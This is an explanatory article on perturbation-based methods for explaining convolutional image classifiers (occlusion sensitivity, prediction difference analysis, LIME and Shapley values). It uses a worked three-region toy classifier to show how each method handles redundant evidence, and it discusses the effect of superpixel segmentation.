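# Explaining convolutional image classifiers by perturbing and resampling their inputs

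## How altering an image can explain a classifier's decision

Perturbation-based explanation is a family of techniques for finding which parts of an image a classifier relies on when it assigns the image to a class. An analyst makes a deliberate change to the image, called a perturbation, such as covering a patch of it, then runs the classifier on the changed copy and records how much the output changes. After many perturbations, the analyst combines the results, usually into a picture that marks the regions whose alteration affected the output. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes the approach as "an input-output experiment". The description fits because the basic form of the approach requires no theory of what happens inside the classifier.

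Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks. In 2012, one such network had an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that nobody clearly understood why these networks performed so well, and that without that understanding, people could improve them only by trial and error.

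### What goes in and what comes out

A convolutional network takes in an image as a grid of numbers. The network that Zeiler and Fergus examined accepts a crop of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour planes, or 150,528 numbers. Its first layer slides 96 small filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The layer then sets negative responses to zero and keeps the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, which produces a coarser grid for the next layer to filter. The last few layers combine information from the whole image and output one number for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

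That number is the class score, and it comes in two forms. The raw score for class c, written S_c, can take any value. A final step called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The choice between raw score and probability matters because a class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose a network has only two classes and gives a photograph a raw score of 5 for "dog" and 3 for "ball". The probability of "dog" is 0.88. If covering the ball lowers the raw score for "ball" to 1 and leaves "dog" at 5, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.98. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw score when they generated images to maximise a class, because an optimiser can raise a probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

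Perturbation methods need a separate forward pass (one run of the network on one image) for every altered copy of the image. A method that uses a thousand altered copies needs a thousand forward passes for a single explanation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, count this among the main drawbacks of the approach.

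The analyst wants a heat map, also called a saliency map, which assigns each pixel or region a number for its importance to a class score. Simonyan and colleagues define the task as ranking the pixels of a given image by their influence on a given network's score for a given class. Because the ranking depends on the class, one photograph can have several heat maps. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows a photograph of some sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, detects both sheep and a cow. The map for "sheep" highlights the white animals, and the map for "cow" highlights a black one. The network had apparently classified the black sheep as a cow, perhaps because its training data contained few black sheep.

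A heat map is meant to show which parts of an image a classifier relies on, though people easily mistake it for a picture of where the object is. Zeiler and Fergus suspected that a classifier might recognise an object by its surroundings, in which case a correct map should mark them. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network labels the image "car" because of the road, a map that marks the road is right, and a person who marks the car is wrong about the network. Faithfulness is how far a heat map reflects what the network relies on, as opposed to what people find plausible.

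### The choices behind every method

Researchers have proposed many ways of altering images and combining the results. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 methods, some for images and some for other data, that all remove parts of the input and measure the effect on the model. In their framework, three choices fully define a method: how it removes parts of the input, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the measurements. For images, it helps to split the first choice into which pixels to alter together and what to replace them with.

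Because single pixels are numerous and almost meaningless on their own, most methods alter square patches, cells of a coarse grid, or superpixels, which are connected groups of similar pixels treated as one region. A mask records which pixels to alter. It is an array the size of the image that holds 1 where the method keeps a pixel, 0 where it removes one, and a value in between where it only dims one.

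Removal itself is awkward, because a network has no way to accept a missing pixel. It needs all 150,528 numbers every time, and something has to stand where the removed pixels were. With x for the image, m for the mask and r for the replacement values, the altered image is

x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r

where ⊙ multiplies the arrays pixel by pixel. If r is zero everywhere, this reduces to multiplying the image by the mask. Covert and colleagues add a formal condition for calling this removal: two images that agree on the kept pixels must give the same output, whatever the removed pixels held. A constant colour meets the condition. Blurring does not, as a large smooth shape such as a mountain survives it. Nor is a constant colour neutral, since a plain patch brings edges of its own to which the network may respond.

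Perturbation methods for images usually measure the network's score for one class on the image under study, either as a probability or as a raw score. An analyst could instead measure the network's error against the true label, which would show which regions help the network to be right rather than which regions raise a score. Probabilities can also be misleading. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) reports that common image classifiers are badly miscalibrated on images altered to explain their decisions, so a probability of 0.9 on a half-covered photograph need not mean that the network is right nine times in ten.

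The last choice is how to combine the responses. An image with d regions has 2^d versions, since each region can be kept or removed, so a 7 by 7 grid of patches gives about 563 trillion. Let u(S) be the class score when only the regions in the set S remain. A complete account of how the network responds to removal would list u(S) for every S, but for a real image that list is too long to compute or read. Every method therefore has to sample the list and summarise the results. Some methods give every region a number, while others select a set of regions. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025), for example, defines an explanation as the smallest set of pixels that suffices for the network to give the same answer.

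The table below classifies seven image methods using the framework of Covert and colleagues. It omits the choice of which model behavior to analyze because all seven use the network's prediction for a single image.

| Method | What replaces the removed pixels | How the responses become an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Drop in the score when one region goes |
| PredDiff | Likely values, given the bordering pixels | Drop in the score when one region goes |
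| LIME | A default such as grey | Coefficients of a simple additive model fitted to many masked copies |
| RISE | Zeros | Mean score over the masks that keep a pixel |
| Meaningful Perturbations | Blur | A small region whose removal brings the score down |
| Extremal Perturbations | Blur | A region of fixed size that keeps the score high on its own |
| FIDO-CA | Content from a generative model | A small region that keeps the score high on its own |

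Occlusion differs from PredDiff only in the filling and from RISE only in the summary. In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a longer version of the same work, Covert, Lundberg and Lee stress that these choices are independent, so any removal can go with any summary. Their experiments include more than 60 new methods made by recombining parts of old ones. When two heat maps of the same image disagree, an analyst can look for the cause in these choices. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues argue in *GRANITE* (2026) that once two methods explain the same behaviour of the same model, they can disagree only because of what they put in place of the removed parts or how they treat interactions, the cases in which the effect of one part depends on whether another is present.

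The choice of summary affects what the resulting scores can be used for. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) describes a game in which three players together earn 8, and credits each player with the average earnings of all the teams that include that player. The credits are 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to 15.25, nearly twice what the players earned. They may be acceptable for ranking the players but would be useless for dividing the earnings among them.

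Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning behind perturbation methods to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which holds that if two cases differ in only one circumstance and have different outcomes, that circumstance is a cause of the difference or part of one. Covering a region of an image produces such a pair of cases, provided that the covering changes nothing else that matters. Much of the dispute over perturbation methods is about whether this condition holds.

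Because methods disagree, researchers need ways to grade their maps, and two measures from Petsiuk and colleagues are used throughout the literature. To compute the deletion score, researchers remove pixels from the image in order of claimed importance, plot the class score as they do so, and measure the area under the curve. A low value counts as good. For the insertion score, they instead add pixels in that order to a blank or blurred canvas, and a high value counts as good.

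### Small noise, and access to the network's internals

An analyst can also make tiny changes throughout an image instead of removing a whole region. In *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017) multiply each pixel by a random factor close to 1, drawn from 1 + N(0, 0.1), and repeat this to get 50 noisy copies of one photograph. For each copy, they record the network's final output and the activity of individual neurons inside it. One of their two measures ranks neurons by how closely their activity varies with the output across the copies.

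No evidence goes missing in this procedure. A face under light noise is still a face, and the experiment shows how the network behaves in the immediate neighbourhood of the image. Removal puts a counterfactual question: what would the score have been without the face? The answers can come apart, because a network may hold steady under noise and still change its decision when the face disappears. (Shrink the noise towards nothing and the result is the derivative of the class score, on which gradient maps rest.)

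Methods also differ in how much access to the network they require. A black-box method needs only the network's inputs and outputs, not its weights, gradients or neuron activity. RISE is a black-box method, and Petsiuk and colleagues point out that the same procedure works on any architecture without new code. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) class methods that modify the input as black-box and methods that trace a score backwards through the layers as white-box.

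Some methods that alter the input also need access to the network's internals. Meaningful Perturbations finds its mask by sending error signals back through the network, which requires full access, and Lengerich and colleagues read neurons inside it. Someone with black-box access, who can only submit images and receive scores, can therefore use only some of the methods in the table. All of the methods explain a network after training and leave it unchanged. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, call such explanations passive or post-hoc, in contrast to networks whose designers build the explanation in.

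### A classifier with three regions

Real networks have far too many regions for anyone to list every u(S). A made-up classifier with three regions allows it. Let A and B be the two eyes of an animal and C the background, and let each x equal 1 when its region is present and 0 when the analyst has removed it. The class score is

f = 0.8 · min(1, xA + xB) + 0.1 · xC

The first term reaches its full 0.8 as soon as one eye is visible, and a second eye adds nothing to it. A and B are redundant evidence. Shrikumar and colleagues use a two-input network with the same kind of ceiling to show how explanation methods can go wrong. The background adds a little on its own account. These are the eight scores:

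| Regions present | Class score |
|---|---|
| None (empty image) | 0 |
| A | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.9 |
| A, B and C (full image) | 0.9 |

Three of the four choices are already settled here: the regions are given, removal is clean, and the output is f. Only the choice of summary remains, and any method that assigns numbers to the regions has to compute them from these eight entries. The background is easy to score because C adds 0.1 whatever else is in the image. The eyes, A and B, are harder because each adds 0.8 when the other is removed and nothing when the other is present. The summary has to determine which region matters most to this classifier and what number a heat map should give it.

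## Covering one region at a time

The simplest way to build a heat map is to remove one region, record how far the class score falls, restore the region and move on to the next. Zeiler and Fergus did this to test whether their ImageNet network recognised objects or only the objects' usual surroundings.

Their test is now known as occlusion sensitivity. The analyst first runs the network on the untouched photograph, then places a grey square over one corner and runs it again. After that, as Grün and colleagues describe it, the analyst moves the square by a fixed step, left to right and top to bottom, until it has crossed the whole image. The map shows, for each position i of the square,

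drop(i) = f(x) − f(x with square i covered)

where f is the class score. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability of the correct class itself, so important regions appear in their maps as dips.

Zeiler and Fergus showed three photographs. The first is of a pomeranian with a ball, and the probability of "pomeranian" drops sharply when the square covers the dog's face. A second map records the most probable label for each position of the square. The label is "pomeranian" almost everywhere but changes to "tennis ball" when the square hides the face and leaves the ball visible. In a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, and in a photograph of a dog among people, it was most sensitive to the dog. They concluded that the network was locating the objects.

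Three photographs are too few to show how often that holds. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, used a related method to compare three networks. They found that AlexNet, the 2012 network whose design Zeiler and Fergus started from, seemed to rely more on context than the other two. In a photograph of a balloon, it relied partly on the sky. Their comparison covered only two images, and the answer may well vary by network and photograph.

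Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the activity of neurons inside the network. Their recordings suggest that a strong internal response is a poor guide to what the decision depends on. In the car photograph, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the class score depended most on the wheel. In the photograph with people, the strongest feature responded to faces, but the score depended on the dog.

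### Window size and stride

The analyst has to choose the width of the square, w, and the step between positions, called the stride, s. For an image n pixels wide, the number of forward passes is

(⌊(n − w) / s⌋ + 1)²

plus one for the untouched image. A 35-pixel square on a 224-pixel image has 190 positions in each direction at a stride of 1, which makes 36,100 passes. A stride of 7 reduces this to 784, at the price of a coarser map.

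A large square blurs the map even when the stride is small. If the network depends on a detail 5 pixels wide, a 35-pixel square moved one pixel at a time overlaps it at 39 horizontal positions, so the detail can appear up to 39 pixels wide on the map. A smaller square locates the detail more precisely but may hide too little of a larger object to affect the score.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, which introduced a widely used gradient map, compared squares 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide on a photograph of a cat and a dog. They preferred 35 pixels as a compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance, judging the maps by how they looked rather than by how faithful they were to the network. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, later used 64-pixel squares,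 which hide about 8% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, compared with 2.4% for a 35-pixel square.

The score can also rise when the square covers a region. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that such regions may contain evidence for a competing class, as the dog does when the class is "tiger cat". Valois and colleagues point out that the score may fall because a covered photograph is unlike the training images, rather than because the network used the hidden region.

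### Prediction difference analysis

Prediction difference analysis tries to estimate what the classifier would predict if it did not know what a region contained. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed the method in 2008, and Zintgraf and colleagues adapted it to convolutional networks. The original proposal included three ways of making a feature unknown. The first is to mark it as missing, which few classifiers allow. The second is to retrain the classifier without it, which is impractical for images because every region would need its own network. The third is to try many possible values and average the predictions:

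p(c | x∖i) = Σ_v p(x_i = v | x∖i) · p(c | x∖i, x_i = v)

Here x∖i is the image without region i, and v runs over everything the region could contain. The first factor is the probability of v given the rest of the image, and the second is the network's probability for class c when v fills the region.

The first factor is hard to estimate. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko replaced it with p(x_i), which ignores the rest of the image. Because a pixel usually resembles its neighbours, Zintgraf and colleagues considered this too crude and instead sampled each filling based on the pixels immediately around the region.

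The method then compares the two predictions as log-odds, a measure called the weight of evidence:

WE_i = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x∖i), where odds = p / (1 − p)

A value of 1 means the region doubled the odds of the class, and a negative value means it lowered them. Log-odds give more weight to changes in probability near 0 or 1. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 gives a value of 0.58, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 gives 1.17. Because the odds are infinite at a probability of 1, Zintgraf and colleagues first apply a small correction that keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1.

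The original method removed one feature at a time, which for an image would mean one pixel. Zintgraf and colleagues removed patches instead:

1. Select a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and the 14 by 14 patch that surrounds it.
2. Draw ten fillings for the inner patch from a multivariate normal distribution, conditioned on the surrounding pixels.
3. Run the network on all ten altered images and average the probabilities for the class.
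4. Compute the weight of evidence and add it to the total for every pixel in the inner patch.
5. Repeat for every possible position of the patch, then divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that contained it.

On a 224-pixel image, this takes 46,225 patches and 462,250 forward passes. Zintgraf and colleagues reported average times of 20, 30 and 70 minutes per image for the three networks they tested. Removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, though they had expected none. Single-pixel maps were hard to interpret, however, because it was unclear why some pixels counted for the class and others against it. Very large patches made the maps blurry.

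The signs can be informative at a suitable patch size. In a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "cockatoo", the bird's face supported the label and parts of its body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues thought the body was probably evidence for "white wolf", the network's second-ranked class. They also compared probability maps with raw-score maps for an elephant photograph whose top three predicted classes were all kinds of elephant. The raw-score maps looked alike, whereas the probability maps highlighted the ears as the feature that separated one kind from the others.

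When a patch's replacement is sampled from its surroundings, the patch receives a high value only if it matters to the class and is also hard to predict from its neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues regard this as an improvement, and their maps did concentrate more closely on the object. But a network may depend on a patch that is easy to predict. If the sampler fills a gap in a zebra's coat with more stripes, the prediction will barely change, however much the network relies on stripes.

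### When the evidence is redundant

Both methods compare the full image with an image that lacks one region. For the three-region classifier, f = 0.8 · min(1, xA + xB) + 0.1 · xC, that gives the following results, treating the class score as a probability:

| Region removed | Remaining score | Drop | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (one eye) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B (other eye) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
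| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.17 |

The background is the only region with a value above zero. But either eye alone gives a score of 0.8, while the background alone gives 0.1. An analyst asking whether this classifier uses the object or its context would wrongly conclude that it uses the context.

The error arises because the analyst removes each eye only while the other is still visible, so the score does not change. Using log-odds would not correct this, because they are computed from the same two equal scores, and neither would better filling, because the removal in this example is already perfect. Shrikumar and colleagues list Zeiler and Fergus's test and Zintgraf and colleagues' method among those that may underestimate the importance of features for this reason.

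The same thing can happen with trained networks. In *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, Gu and Tresp (2019) took a photograph of two zebras and removed a head or part of a body. They ran the altered images through five well-known networks, and the probability of "zebra" never changed by more than 0.01. In ResNet, removing the head raised the probability from 0.9985 to 0.9987.

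Some of this stability comes from measuring probabilities, which change little near 1 even when the log-odds change a lot. In VGG16, removing the head lowered the probability only from 0.9999 to 0.9995, but this is a weight of evidence of roughly 2.3, about twice the value for the background in the table above. Log-odds therefore reveal some effects that a difference in probabilities would hide. However, ResNet's slight rise is still a rise in log-odds, and Gu and Tresp report that using raw scores did not always remove the problem, citing ResNet and Inception-v3 as examples.

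They also show a tiger photograph in which prediction difference analysis marked the grass as relevant. They suggest this may be because removing part of the tiger hardly affects the score when the rest of the tiger is still there, while removing some grass causes a small drop. This would be the error in the three-region example, but they did not test whether the network really ignored the grass.

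Whether a value of zero is wrong depends on what the value means. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, suggest that when each of two features is sufficient alone, a good method might give them equal importance. To test this, they optimised two patches on a background of noise so that either patch alone produces the same output as both together. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because each method defines importance through its own assumptions. On that view, zero is correct for an eye if importance means the loss from removing that eye alone. The heat map becomes misleading when someone reads it as a list of everything the classifier uses. If removing a region cleanly causes a large drop, the score depended on that region, but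 a drop of zero could mean either that the network ignored the region or that other evidence in the image was enough without it.

This also matters when occlusion is used as a standard for judging other methods. Selvaraju and colleagues called occlusion an obvious reference for judging faithfulness and checked how well their gradient maps agreed with it. For the three-region classifier, a map that marked both eyes would agree poorly with the occlusion map but describe the classifier better.

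### Larger windows and joint removal

If the two eyes are close together, a larger square can cover both. The score then falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the map shows a drop of 0.8 at that position. The drop shows that something under the square matters a great deal, but not whether it was one eye, both eyes or the nose between them. The larger square also fails when the redundant regions are far apart, as with two zebras on opposite sides of a photograph. A square that covers the whole image can't show which part of it matters.

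An analyst can remove several regions together even if they are not neighbours. Removing A and B lowers the score by 0.8, while removing either eye with the background lowers it by 0.1. If each region receives the average drop over the pairs that contain it, A and B each get 0.45 and C gets 0.1, so the eyes rank first. But if there were a third eye that was also sufficient alone, removing any two eyes would again leave the score unchanged, and the analyst would have to remove all three. A 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of cells and 18,424 triples, so testing larger groups soon becomes impractical. Other methods remove many regions at random instead.

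Gu and Tresp's solution is to remove everything except one patch. They divide the resulting loss in score equally among the removed regions. With three regions, this is the same as removing pairs, and it gives the same values of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. For real photographs, they crop the image to the patch and enlarge it to fill the network's input, so they need no replacement values. They report that the method runs hundreds of times faster than prediction difference analysis. It works best if the network can recognise things at different sizes and positions. Gu and Tresp say it is unsuitable for networks trained on images with the object in a fixed position, such as images of handwritten digits.

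Keeping one region at a time misjudges evidence that works only in combination, whereas removing one at a time misses evidence that has a substitute. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 only when regions A and B are both present, and ignores region C. Removing one region at a time gives A, B and C the correct values of 1, 1 and 0. Keeping one region at a time always leaves a score of 0, so Gu and Tresp's rule gives all three regions the same value, even though C is irrelevant.

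Valois and colleagues describe another way to handle substitutes, taken from the theory of actual causality. A region counts as a cause if the analyst can remove some other regions without changing the output, and then change it by removing this region too. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other regions that must be removed first. In the three-region classifier, each eye has a responsibility of 1/2, because the other eye must be removed first. The background has a responsibility of 1, because removing it alone changes the score, so it still ranks first. Responsibility depends only on whether the output changes, not on how much.

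The ranking reverses if the output is a decision instead of a score. Suppose the classifier answers "animal" whenever the score is above 0.5. Removing the background then never changes the answer, whatever else is missing, so the background's responsibility is 0, while each eye's is still 1/2. On a real image, computing these values exactly would again require searching through combinations of regions.

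## Fitting a simple model to many masked copies: LIME and Shapley values

Occlusion gives both eyes of the three-region classifier a value of zero because it never removes them together. Removing a random half of the regions, many times over, produces copies with both eyes, one eye or neither. The scores of these copies include the effect of removing both eyes, but each score can reflect several removals at once. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses regression to separate the effects. It fits an additive formula to the scores, with one term per region, and takes each region's coefficient as its importance. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed the method for classifiers of any kind.

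### LIME for images

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the steps and default settings of the standard software:

1. Segment the image into superpixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour. It produced about 60 superpixels per image on the ImageNet photographs they used.
2. Draw 1,000 random masks by tossing a fair coin for every superpixel.
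3. Make a copy of the image for each mask, filling the superpixels that are switched off with their own mean colour.
4. Run the network on every copy and record the class score.
5. Give each copy a weight, which is lower the more superpixels are missing.
6. Fit a weighted ridge regression that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible.
7. Colour the superpixels by coefficient, or highlight only the top few, usually the five with the largest positive coefficients.

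In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction by Inception, a large convolutional network. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) reports 4.4 seconds for Inception-v3 on a recent graphics card.

Ribeiro and colleagues state the aim in a general form:

explanation = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

G is a family of models simple enough for a person to read, L measures how badly g reproduces the network f on the weighted copies, and Ω penalises complexity. With the software's defaults, this becomes a search for the coefficients b that minimise

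Σ_i π_i · (y_i − b_0 − Σ_j b_j z_ij)² + λ Σ_j b_j²

Here y_i is the class score of copy i, π_i is its weight, and z_ij is 1 if superpixel j is visible in that copy and 0 if not. The last term makes this a ridge regression, which discourages large coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui leave the term out of their analysis because it has little influence at the default settings. The original version instead limited complexity by first selecting a fixed number of superpixels, then fitting ordinary least squares to those alone.

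Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a photograph of a dog and an acoustic guitar, which Inception labelled "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32. The superpixels for that label included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake looked reasonable.

They also tested whether LIME finds the features that a classifier really uses, by training small text classifiers that used at most ten words for any document. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. A procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on decision trees because the evidence was again redundant, so removing a single word often changed nothing. The experiment doesn't show that LIME does equally well on photographs, where the features a classifier really uses aren't known.

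The presence or absence of superpixels can't explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". An additive formula may also fit badly if the network responds to combinations of regions.

### How local the explanation is

The "local" in LIME's name refers to the weights. By default,

π = exp(−D² / 2ν²), where D = 1 − √(share of superpixels still visible)

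and ν, the kernel width, is 0.25. A copy with a tenth of its superpixels missing gets a weight of 0.98, one with half missing gets 0.50, and one with nine tenths missing gets 0.02.

These weights favor copies close to the original, but coin-toss masks almost never produce such copies. With 60 superpixels, about 97% of the masks remove between 22 and 38 of them, and a mask that removes six or fewer comes up about once in 20 billion draws. The regression therefore mostly describes how the network responds when around half the superpixels are missing. In the original paper, the number of visible superpixels was also random, which produces more copies that are only lightly altered.

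The three-region classifier shows what the weights do. It has only eight masks, so no sampling is necessary. If all eight count equally and there is no ridge penalty, each coefficient is the mean score with the region present minus the mean score with it absent. For eye A this is 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40. Eye B also gets 0.40, and the background gets 0.10. Other weightings give other answers:

| Weighting of the masks | A (one eye) | B (other eye) | C |
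|---|---|---|---|
| Only the full image and copies lacking one region | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| LIME's default width of 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| All eight masks equal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The first row is the occlusion map. Covert and colleagues prove that, for any classifier, fitting the regression only to the full image and the copies that lack one region gives the occlusion values. They also show that equal weights give the Banzhaf value from game theory. As the kernel narrows, LIME moves towards occlusion and begins to miss redundant evidence.

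The same kernel width can have very different effects depending on the number of superpixels, so changing the segmentation also changes how much the kernel matters. In an image with 60 regions, the default width would give each eye about 0.39, almost the same as equal weights would, because nearly all the masks remove a similar number of regions.

### What the coefficients converge to

Two runs of LIME draw different masks and give different coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that with enough masks the coefficients settle on fixed values, which depend only on the network, the image and the settings. For a wide kernel, the limit for superpixel j is

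b_j = 2 · (E[f | z_j = 1] − E[f])

This is twice the difference between the average score of copies in which j is visible and the average score of all copies. In the toy example, each superpixel is visible half the time, so this equals the difference between means.

If a network's score is a sum of several functions, its LIME coefficients are the sums of the coefficients for those functions. For a score that is linear in the pixels, the coefficient of a superpixel is

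b_j = Σ_{u in j} λ_u · (x_u − r_u)

where λ_u is the network's weight on pixel u, x_u is the pixel's value and r_u is its replacement. A superpixel that already has a uniform colour hardly changes when LIME fills it with its mean colour. Its coefficient will be close to zero even if the network relies on it heavily. (For smooth networks in general, Garreau and Mardaoui found that the coefficients resemble a gradient measure added up over each superpixel.)

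They also analysed a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0. If the shape extends over p superpixels, each of these gets roughly 1/2^(p−1) when the kernel is wide, even one that contains only a small part of the shape. In runs on an image of a handwritten digit, with 1,000 masks each, the coefficients matched these predictions.

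Garreau and Mardaoui find this reassuring, because LIME divides the importance equally among the relevant superpixels. But the total importance falls as the number of relevant superpixels grows. Three superpixels get 0.25 each, or 0.75 in total, while six get about 0.03 each, or 0.19 in total. If a detector needs ten superpixels at once, LIME gives them almost no importance, since a random mask keeps all ten only once in 1,024 draws. This is an extreme case, because real networks seldom need every part of an object, but it shows that cutting an object into more pieces can make it look unimportant.

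### Shapley values

The Shapley value avoids this loss. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a team's earnings among the players. Imagine adding the regions to an empty image one at a time, in a random order. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the class score when it arrives, over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{i}} [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S) ]

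D is the set of all d regions, S is a set of regions already in the image, and u(S) is again the class score for S alone. The first bracketed factor is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S are added before i.

In the three-region classifier, eye A adds 0.8 if it comes before eye B in the order and nothing if it comes after. Each happens in half the orders, so A and B each get 0.40. The background gets 0.10. The equally weighted regression gives the same values.

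The two methods give different results when there are more than two substitutes. Suppose the animal has three eyes, any one of which is enough for the full 0.8. In the equally weighted regression, an eye adds something only when both others are absent, which is true of a quarter of their combinations, so each eye gets 0.20. In the Shapley calculation, an eye adds 0.8 if it comes before the other two, which happens in a third of the orders, so each gets 0.267. The three Shapley values add up to 0.8, but the regression coefficients add up to only 0.6. With five such eyes, the background has a larger regression coefficient (0.10) than each eye (0.05), while each eye still has a larger Shapley value (0.16) than the background. With nine eyes, the background has the larger Shapley value too, although the eyes' values still add up to 0.8. Someone reading a Shapley map should therefore add up the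 values of an object's regions before comparing the object with its surroundings.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's regression can produce Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, removes the ridge penalty and replaces LIME's weights with

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula gives the greatest weight to copies with almost everything or almost nothing visible. With 60 regions, copies that keep only one region or lack only one make up about 22% of the total weight, yet LIME's coin tosses practically never produce them.

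The formula gives the empty image and the full image infinite weight, which forces the regression to match both scores exactly. LIME has no such constraint. In the three-region example, the equally weighted fit has an intercept of 0.20, so it predicts 1.1 for the full image, whose real score is 0.9. KernelSHAP has the same three coefficients but an intercept of 0, so it predicts exactly 0.9.

Lundberg and Lee justify the choice of weights by three properties, or axioms:

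- **Local accuracy:** the values add up to the difference between the score of the full image and the score of the empty one.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the original input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the network changes so that a region's contribution rises or stays the same in every context, the region's value doesn't fall.

They show that Shapley values are the only additive explanation with all three properties. LIME's usual weights violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Covert and colleagues point out that Banzhaf values, which come from equal weights, share with Shapley values the properties of treating interchangeable regions equally and giving zero to a region that never affects the score. Unlike Shapley values, they are not guaranteed to add up. Covert and colleagues prefer Shapley values overall but accept that the choice may depend on the use.

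The axioms concern how to summarise the scores u(S) and do not guarantee that the scores are meaningful. A network's output for an image with only one superpixel visible may be close to arbitrary, yet KernelSHAP gives such images some of its largest weights.

Exact Shapley values for 60 regions would take 2^60 forward passes, so KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of masks. An older method averages over a sample of feature orderings. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early account of the KernelSHAP idea, compared the two methods on two decision trees, not image classifiers, and found regression much more accurate. One tree used ten features and the other used three out of a hundred.

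### The choice of regions

LIME and KernelSHAP assign numbers to regions that a separate algorithm has drawn. Redrawing some regions can change the number assigned to another, even when that region and the classifier stay the same. In the example with three eyes, if the segmentation merges two eyes into one region, the third eye's coefficient rises from 0.20 to 0.40 in the equally weighted regression, and its Shapley value rises from 0.267 to 0.40.

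Quickshift, LIME's default superpixel algorithm, has done badly in comparisons. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) tested several algorithms on biological images and found that all the alternatives marked fewer irrelevant areas. A version of the watershed algorithm, which makes small, even superpixels, did best on malaria images but might do worse where the important areas are large and uneven. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that image noise, zebra stripes and partly hidden objects can all spoil automatic superpixels, and lets the user draw regions by hand instead. But an analyst who draws regions around the expected evidence may make unexpected evidence harder to find.

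Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured the effect of segmentation on scanned documents. They trained ResNet-50 to sort documents into 16 types and explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. They compared quickshift and SLIC, another colour-based algorithm, with boxes around the text and with plain grids. They filled removed regions with black and varied the number of masks from 100 to 8,000. Their results include:

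| Regions | Agreement between runs | Fit of the regression (R²) | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Agreement is the average rank correlation between runs with different random masks, where 1 means the runs ranked all regions identically. R² is the share of variation in the class score that the additive formula reproduces.

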